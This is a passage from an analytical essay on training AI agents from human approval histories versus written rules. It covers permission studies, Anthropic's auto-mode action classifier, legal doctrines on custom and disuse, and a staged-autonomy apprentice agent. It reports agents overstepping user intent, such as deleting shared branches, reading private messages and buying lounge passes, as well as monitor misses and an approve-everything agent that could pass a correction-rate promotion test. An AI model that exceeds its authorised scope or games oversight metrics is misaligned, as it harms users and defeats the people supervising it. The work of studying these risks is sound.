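*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that it would be difficult to find a group of careful users and train only on their approvals. The survey covered seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands, using the internet and reading files that contain passwords. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference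 small enough to be due to chance.

Developers who knew more about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and grow tired of more prompts. The survey can't show what caused the gap. Developers who worried more about risks did not consistently review actions more closely, but they were more likely to take some other precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent a task.

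Developers whose software could injure someone if it failed also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. An employer therefore can't assume that records from its most safety-critical teams are the best to learn from. The one encouraging habit was inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to a file. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to passwords.

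### Approving more than the task needs

Some deliberate approvals still make poor training data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying access to an airport lounge or reading private messages. Each approval prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or price.

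One group decided on every action. In the second, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions automatically and asked people about the other ten. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people approved the seven unnecessary actions when a prompt appeared.

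| Action beyond the task | People decide everything | Model screens first | People set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
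| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set rules in advance approved the most. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. In this group, 148 unnecessary actions went ahead, 133 because someone clicked to approve them and 15 because of an "allow" rule.

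The 67% is somewhat too high as a measure of this group's leniency, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. If the count includes the actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% went ahead, still well above the other groups. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The experiment doesn't show why people who wrote rules were more willing to approve, though perhaps having rules made them feel protected.

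An action can go beyond the task and still be what the user wants. Nearly everyone approved a call to confirm a flight leaving that afternoon, which the traveler may be glad of, so this could be a warranted exception. It is harder to believe that so many people wanted an assistant to read their private messages for no reason connected to its work. The messages and the money were also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by approving.

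A model trained on these answers would learn which proposals people let an assistant carry out, which is a poor guide to what the assistant should propose. If the developers then rewarded the assistant for each approval, this would encourage it to offer more insurance and lounge passes.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Several research groups have nevertheless built systems that predict a user's permissions, because constant prompts defeat the purpose of an agent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which of their data it could share with other services. The researchers gave a language model some of each person's decisions, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The model correctly predicted the person's other decisions 85.1%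 of the time.

The test used 7,563 decisions in which people had answered "always share" or "never share". Since 69% of those were "always share", a program that shared everything would have scored 69%. The model scored 66.9% without any of the person's earlier decisions and about 78% with decisions from one to four earlier requests, so it learned something about individuals. It also predicted "share" for 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

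The participants' own choices were often mistaken. The researchers included some requests for data that the task did not need, and only 3% of participants never shared any of it. People shared an unnecessary item 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was not. Much of this leniency therefore came from misunderstanding, like the reviewer's misreading of the London receipt. People were also too cautious with sensitive details, and withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases, sometimes when the task required it.

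The researchers' notes suggest that the test of the model left out the requests for unnecessary data. If so, the 85.1% doesn't show how the model would handle the requests people most often got wrong.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and Huawei did test models on requests like these. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 participants about whether phone apps should have access to things like the camera, contacts or location. Each participant also wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 made the same decisions with and without that participant's statement.

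Reading the statement raised GPT-4o's agreement with the person from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral's from 67.4% to 69.9%. These average gains were modest, but the effect varied widely between people. For one person, agreement with GPT-4o or Mistral rose by 55 percentage points, and for another it fell by 33. The statements seemed to help most when people held strong views and acted on them. They could lower agreement when people described themselves as cautious and then allowed nearly everything, or the reverse.

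In six of the scenarios, the right answer was clearly to refuse, because an app asked for something that brought the user no apparent benefit or was unrelated to what the user was doing. People refused only 55% of the time. With the privacy statements, GPT-4o refused 86.5% of the time, and so agreed with the users' decisions in only 55% of cases. An evaluation based on the agreement rate would have scored the model as little better than chance on the requests where it most improved on the users' judgement.

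Personalising a model can also make it less safe. In those six scenarios, Mistral granted a request that the user had refused in 4.4% of cases without the statements and 8.8% with them. Groschupp and colleagues warn that a model may grant too much when it follows a very permissive statement, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". Across all the tasks, however, both models granted fewer refused requests with the statements than without them.

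The researchers also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions, with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. Of the people who had allowed a request that the model refused, 60% now agreed with the model, compared with 27% of those who had refused a request that it allowed. This comes close to asking the person who made a rule what they want, and it suggests that many of the original approvals were careless or uninformed. But participants answered the second time after reading an argument for one side, and the researchers can't tell how many of them were merely persuaded by it.

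Wang and colleagues propose training a small model on the actions a user has approved and refused, so that it would interrupt less often as it learned. Unlike an "always allow" button, which permanently covers one action, a learned preference could extend to similar actions and fade with time. But Wang and colleagues also say that constant prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", which is a good reason to doubt the approval histories. Fading would not solve this, because the model would rely most on recent decisions, which people made after they had become less careful.

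Past decisions can also make a model stricter. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each person's earlier decisions, its overall agreement with users fell by about one point. It granted fewer requests that users had refused, but refused more that they had allowed. A developer worried only about leniency would welcome this, but some of the extra refusals would stop an app from doing what its user wanted.

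The model could also leave the cases it is unsure of to the user. With a very strict confidence threshold for granting requests and a loose one for refusing them, GPT-4o decided 64% of the requests and never granted one the user had refused. But in 30% of the cases it decided, it refused something the user had allowed. The people who saw its reasons might have accepted many of those refusals, but probably not all.

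*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's earlier responses to learn when to stop and check in. The agent keeps its hard limits separate from what it has learned, so a careless approval might make it ask less often about ordinary work but should not remove a limit the developer set deliberately. When the agent stops, it explains why and mentions any relevant earlier decisions.

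### Checking actions against written criteria

The automated check that outperformed the testers is a language model that compares an agent's actions with written criteria, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. It does not learn from each user's clicks. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal information outside the company or switching off security logs. A list of exceptions allows harmless actions that technically match a rule, such as installing software packages that the project already lists as requirements. Users can edit the rules and the exceptions.

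After applying the rules and exceptions, the check considers what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent deleted branches on a shared server. The check would block this because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

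The check needs the user's messages to do this. Anthropic tried a version that saw only the agent's commands. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the request, the check was too rigid, like an expense agent that has the $50 limit but no information about the cancelled flight.

In tests on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' work, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. These errors usually do little harm, because the agent can look for a safer method, and after several blocks it stops and asks the user. The check did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17%, or about nine. The sample is too small for a precise estimate. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged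 it afterwards, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had already approved. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), a request that did not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the check treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

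A model that learns from approval histories also has to decide what an earlier "yes" covers, because the record of the click doesn't include that information. With written criteria, many actions can be judged without referring to past approvals, so fewer cases depend on this decision. When an action is dangerous but the user might have wanted it, the check still has to interpret what the user said.

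When a request's danger depends on the user's intention, a careful user has an advantage because they know what they meant. Anthropic said that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 89% and 13.6% figures don't show who would do better on such requests, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier,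 so the check may not account for the whole difference.

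## When observed practice should be the target

A developer who knows that people bend a rule has to choose whether a model should follow the people or the rule. Copying the workers in the aircraft factory would have weakened wings, but a model that keeps to the $50 limit in the expense office refuses a stranded technician her dinner. Philosophers have argued for both choices, and courts often have to choose when what people do conflicts with the written rule.

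### What rules leave out

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts rarely are. People cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some facts are too hard for a court to check. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or are content to let a judge fill it. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Developers face the same difficulty when they specify what an AI system should do.

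The paper's main example is a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. Nobody mentioned vases when she took the job, but if one appears in her path, she walks round it, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the worker's contract has implied terms, which she works out by predicting what her community would penalise. If the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase.

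The finance director's policy doesn't mention cancelled flights, so reviewers who approve stranded travellers' dinners are filling a gap in it. A model trained without their decisions would miss that information, which is a strong argument for learning from practice.

The argument doesn't justify training on every approval. Someone who walks round a vase is filling a gap in the instructions, whereas a reviewer who approves an ordinary $58 dinner is contradicting a rule that plainly covers it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish a community's norms from any one person's preferences, and treat learning each as a separate problem. A reviewer's approvals are good evidence of the company's norms only if somebody would object to a bad one, and hardly anybody sees the Friday approvals.

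### Good judgement at the front desk

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka makes a moral case for frontline discretion in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), which draws on his time as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. Staff there had to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to each client's needs, and these aims often conflicted. A receptionist who spends ten extra minutes with a confused client keeps everyone else waiting. Zacka argues that rules cannot settle all such conflicts in advance, so the agency depends on staff who keep all four aims in mind.

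He also describes how staff lose that ability. Under pressure, some become indifferent, some come to see their job as catching cheats, and some devote themselves entirely to the clients they want to rescue. His argument therefore supports copying officials who have avoided these extremes rather than averaging over a whole office. A model trained on one colleague who approves too readily and another who refuses too readily might approve a sensible share of cases but still approve the wrong ones.

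In *Discretion to Disobey* (1973), the philosopher Mortimer Kadish and the law professor Sanford Kadish argued that an official can break a rule and still be doing the job properly. Juries were one of their examples. An American jury is supposed to apply the law as the judge explains it, but it can acquit a defendant who is plainly guilty, and no court will overturn the acquittal. The Kadishes argued that jurors may use this power when the purposes of their role call for it. But jurors must give the rule extra weight and depart from it only when the reasons for doing so are clearly stronger, a standard that avoiding an email about eight dollars would not meet.

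### Accountability, notice and equal treatment

Someone is accountable for a written rule, but nobody has to defend the $60 limit that emerges when tired reviewers approve more than the rule allows. Employees can complain to the finance director about the written $50 limit, and voters can remove the legislators who set speeding fines.

People can also read a written rule before they act. An employee who knows the limit can order a cheaper dinner, but only colleagues who have tested the reviewers' leniency or have friends in the finance office know about it. New and cautious employees keep to $50 or pay the difference themselves. A written rule gives them grounds to complain if a colleague is reimbursed $58 for the same meal.

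These arguments are weaker when everyone knows the practice and nobody reads the rule. The gypsum workers in Gouldner's study had relied on years of tolerance, so the sudden enforcement of the rulebook surprised them.

### Habits, rules and preferences

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from rules. People can share a habit without thinking that anyone ought to follow it. When they hold themselves to a rule, they criticise those who break it and accept that others may criticise them for doing the same. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*, Hart held that a legal system's most basic rules are law because officials embrace them as worth following.

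Hart imagined an observer who watches a traffic signal and learns that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The observer can predict the traffic but may miss that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. *Hart's positivism*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, adds that even an outsider who rejects a group's rules needs to understand that its members accept them. A model trained only to predict recorded decisions is in much the same position as Hart's observer. It can learn how often reviewers approve $58 dinners without learning whether the reviewers think they should approve them.

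The Friday approvals look like a habit, because no reviewer would criticise a colleague for refusing one. The tolerance at the gypsum plant was a rule in Hart's sense, since the men protested when the new manager ended it. But the aircraft workers also had a rule about taps, and foremen scolded workers who used them carelessly. Hart's distinction between habits and rules helps a developer find out whether a group has a norm, but not whether a model should learn it.

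Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the preferences people show in their behaviour are the wrong target for AI altogether. They begin with how developers infer those preferences. A common method assumes that a person chooses option *c* with a probability proportional to

exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

Here *U*(*c*) is how much the person expects to value the option, and *β* is how reliably they pick the better one. The lax reviewers approve three-quarters of the over-limit claims that have no good excuse, which is odds of three to one. The formula implies that they value approving such a claim more than refusing it, by (ln 3)/*β*, or about 1.1/*β*, and that their refusals count as mistakes. It cannot describe reviewers who want to protect the budget but get careless when they are tired, because it models errors as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues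 point out that people's errors are often systematic.

Better measurement would not fully answer their objection. When people compare two chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they usually judge how well each answer meets a standard, and their choices are evidence of what that standard requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. On this view, an expense agent should do what a good expense reviewer would do, and past approvals are one source of evidence for what that is.

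The paper also shows how a majority can be the wrong guide. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That is useful evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should do it, and the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. People also disagree about the standards, which makes the proposal harder to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no definitive list, even for a general-purpose assistant, and expect society to decide collectively, though few companies negotiate their travel policies with the employees who travel.

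### Conduct under a contract

American contract law lets the parties' conduct affect their contract, within limits. The West Virginia Code's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* is that state's version of a section of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for commercial transactions. It applies where a contract calls for a party to perform repeatedly. If the other party knows how the first is performing, has a chance to object and accepts the performance, their conduct becomes a "course of performance". A court can use it to interpret the contract, add to its terms or decide that a party has waived one. The drafters' commentary, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explains that an agreement's meaning depends on the parties' words and actions, read in light of commercial practices.

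Suppose a mill agrees to deliver flour to a bakery "early in the day". It delivers at ten every week for a year, and the bakery's manager signs for each delivery without complaint. Those deliveries are good evidence that ten o'clock is early enough. If the contract had said "before 8 a.m.", the same deliveries could not change what that term means, because express terms prevail when a court cannot reasonably reconcile them with conduct. The bakery might still have waived the deadline by accepting late deliveries for so long.

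The West Virginia Code also ranks the kinds of conduct. What the parties did under this contract counts for more than what they did under earlier ones, and both count for more than the customs of their trade. A developer could reasonably rank training data the same way, giving a company's decisions under its current policy more weight than its decisions under an old policy or decisions made at other companies.

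The requirements of knowledge and a chance to object are even more useful. A finance director's silence is some evidence of consent if the director has read a monthly list of over-limit approvals for two years and said nothing, but it is no evidence if the director has never seen such a list. The claims database looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask which one applies.

### Custom and disuse

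Even an entire industry can be too careless. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Several other tugs had taken shelter on the way. Neither tug received the evening forecast of stronger winds, because their owner had not supplied radios and the crews' own sets were not working. The court had to decide whether the tugs were at fault for lacking working radios when only one shipping line equipped its tugs with them.

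Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, ruled that they were. In the passage reprinted in Whitney's *Case brief*, an economics course handout, he accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but said it does not set the standard, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The case did not require him to go that far, because tug owners had no settled custom about radios. But his remark is a good reason not to assume a practice is safe because it is common. NAVSIM makes that assumption when it forgives any violation that the human driver also committed.

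Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a law because people have ignored it for so long, a doctrine called desuetude. Neely (1992) applied it for West Virginia's highest court in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*. The manager of an oil company had embezzled nearly $400,000, and the owner's son, a lawyer, offered him a choice between repaying the money and facing prosecution. A state law with roots in the reign of Elizabeth I made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting. A committee of the state bar wanted the court to reprimand the son publicly.

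Neely dismissed the charges and set three conditions for a criminal law to lapse. The law must forbid only acts that are not wrong in themselves, people must have broken it openly and widely for a long time, and officials must have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. The last reported prosecution in West Virginia under the law in this case was in 1938. Neely's main concern was fair notice, because nobody in the lawyer's position would have expected to be breaking a law that anyone enforced. He added that the lawyer would surely not have left such an obvious paper trail if he had thought he was doing wrong.

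The decision was narrow. Victims could negotiate for the return of their own money, but demanding an extra $20,000 for their silence remained a crime. The legislature could also revive the law by passing it again.

In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result about a very different law. Prosecutors had charged a Washington restaurant company under local laws of 1872 and 1873, which had fallen into disuse, for refusing to serve Black customers. The company won in the court of appeals, but the Supreme Court reversed and held that officials do not repeal or change a law by failing to enforce it.

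In *Printz*, the victim of the theft wanted to settle, although a future employer of the embezzler might have preferred a public trial. In *Thompson*, the lack of enforcement hurt the people the law existed to protect. A developer who saw only that nobody had enforced either law for years could not have told the two cases apart.

### Five tests for a practice

These arguments and cases suggest five questions for a developer to ask before training a model to copy a practice:

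1. Would the rule's author ratify the practice, knowing all the facts?
2. Could the organisation announce it publicly?
3. Who bears its cost, and did they have any say?
4. Do people in the same position get the same treatment?
5. Would it still work if a model applied it to every case at machine speed?

Aristotle's test for equity is whether whoever wrote the rule would approve the exception, but that approval is not always enough. The aircraft factory's managers might have agreed to let workers use taps, but pilots would still have borne the risk. A practice that burdens people who cannot object should probably fail even if it passes every other test.

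An organization can have good reasons to keep a practice private. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1984 that the law sometimes benefits when courts excuse people in ways the public doesn't know about. If everyone knew exactly how much pressure excuses a crime, some people would give in too soon. A company might similarly reimburse the occasional $52 dinner without wanting to advertise it. Such a practice is harder to keep secret when a model reviews the claims, because employees can submit different amounts until they find where it starts refusing.

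If reviewers make exceptions for stranded managers but not for stranded technicians, the company should fix the uneven treatment by extending the exception to technicians rather than abolishing it.

The question about machine speed also applies to the written rule. Legislators may have set a speeding fine assuming that officers would catch few drivers and ignore those going one mile per hour over the limit. A network of cameras that fined every such driver would follow the text but might impose far more punishment than the legislators intended. When a rule fails this test, someone with authority should rewrite it before a model enforces it.

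### The shirt, the ticket and the click

The shop's "original condition" policy, read literally, rules out returning the shirt that arrived torn. Some of the people DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues questioned said the customer was not at fault, or the business was liable for damage in shipping. The policy's author would very likely agree. The shop could print the exception on its website and ask every customer for the same evidence. It would bear the cost itself or recover it from the carrier.

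If a model accepted returns of torn shirts at machine speed, some customers would tear a shirt and claim it had arrived that way. But the shop could ask for a photograph on delivery and look into any sudden rise in torn shirts, which might reveal a fault at its warehouse. So a model should learn to accept these returns. Arguably, they don't even require an exception, because the shirt is in the condition in which the customer received it. Refusing the return would be an unreasonable reading of the policy.

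The speeding ticket written at 9 mph over the limit does much worse. Nothing suggests that the legislature wanted officers to record a false speed, and the patrol could hardly announce that they do. Other road users bear some of the harm, and whether a driver gets the discount depends partly on the officer and the driver's race. If a model gave everyone the discount, no one would pay the higher fines.

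The model need not fine every driver in full. A driver taking an injured child to hospital may deserve only a warning, and the legislature could set a lower fine for first offences. Officers could then be lenient and still record the true speed, which would give developers accurate records of both speed and leniency.

Users who click "approve" by reflex would probably approve most of the same commands if they read them, but a programmer would hesitate to tell an employer about the habit of clicking without reading. Colleagues and customers are also harmed if an approved command deletes their data. Users may also treat the same command differently depending on how many prompts came before it.

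Approving commands without reading them is more dangerous when a model does it at machine speed. Suppose one command in a thousand would destroy something valuable. A person who approves 200 commands a day this way lets through about one destructive command in a five-day week. A model that approves 100,000 a day for a whole company lets through about 100 a day. The approval prompt was also supposed to give someone a moment to think, and a model that answers at once removes that moment.

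Many of those clicks still reflect a practice worth keeping, such as letting the agent install software that the project already lists as a requirement. A manager can't apply the five tests to a thousand rows marked "approved", so somebody first has to work out what norm the approvals follow and put it into words.

### An agent that only watches at first

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an AI agent should learn how a professional makes decisions before it does any work. In the first stage, the agent only observes interactions between people and forms hypotheses about the professional's decisions, without producing any output. The professional then reviews these hypotheses with the agent in a guided dialogue and confirms which are right. After a set number of sessions, a person must explicitly authorise the agent to start drafting.

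The agent gains independence one skill at a time. At first, a supervisor reviews every draft in isolation. Next, the agent prepares work that takes effect only when a person approves it, and finally it acts alone under monitoring. Each promotion needs a recorded human authorisation. If quality falls, the system demotes the agent automatically.

In the expense office, such an agent could listen to the technician's phone call, which isn't recorded in the claims database. After a few weeks it might propose two norms: "pay for over-limit meals when a cancelled flight leaves no cheaper choice" and "pay for meals up to $60 on Friday afternoons". The finance director could accept one and reject the other in a minute, without reviewing hundreds of claims.

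It matters that the director does this, because the reviewer might sincerely confirm that small overruns are fine. Weber and Taneja give the task to the professional whose methods the agent is learning. That works well for a consultant who sets her own standards, but in the expense office that person would be the reviewer.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that many explanations fit any set of observations. In a dialogue, the agent could narrow them down by asking about cases that had not come up, for example whether the company would have paid for the technician's dinner if a cheaper kitchen had been open.

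The later promotions have the same problem as scoring by agreement. Weber and Taneja measure the share of an agent's outputs that a person corrects. To be promoted, the agent needs a share that is below a set threshold and lower than it was three measurement periods earlier. If a validated quality score exists, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. Suppose the reviewers in the lax office correct every decision they would have made differently. They would correct 4% of decisions by an agent that approves everything, and 12% of decisions by an agent that applies the policy and its exceptions correctly. With a threshold of 5%, only the agent that approves everything could qualify.

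Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional test cases to find out. These would expose an inattentive reviewer, but they would expose an attentive, lenient one only if the finance director supplied the correct answers. A similar test, perhaps a proposed norm that no sensible director would accept, could check whether the director was validating norms without thinking.

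The observation stage remains untested. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and material from a single source, and another model scored the answers on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they turned the source material into explicit guidance on method and style. The pilot did not test whether an agent can infer norms by watching people, or whether a person reviewing those norms will reject the bad ones.

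An organisation also needs a lawful basis for watching people at work and must respect the rights of everyone it observes. Weber and Taneja say it must settle both matters before the first stage begins. An agent that listened to the office's calls would learn why the technician's dinner cost $64, but it would also hear the salesman talk about his father's death.
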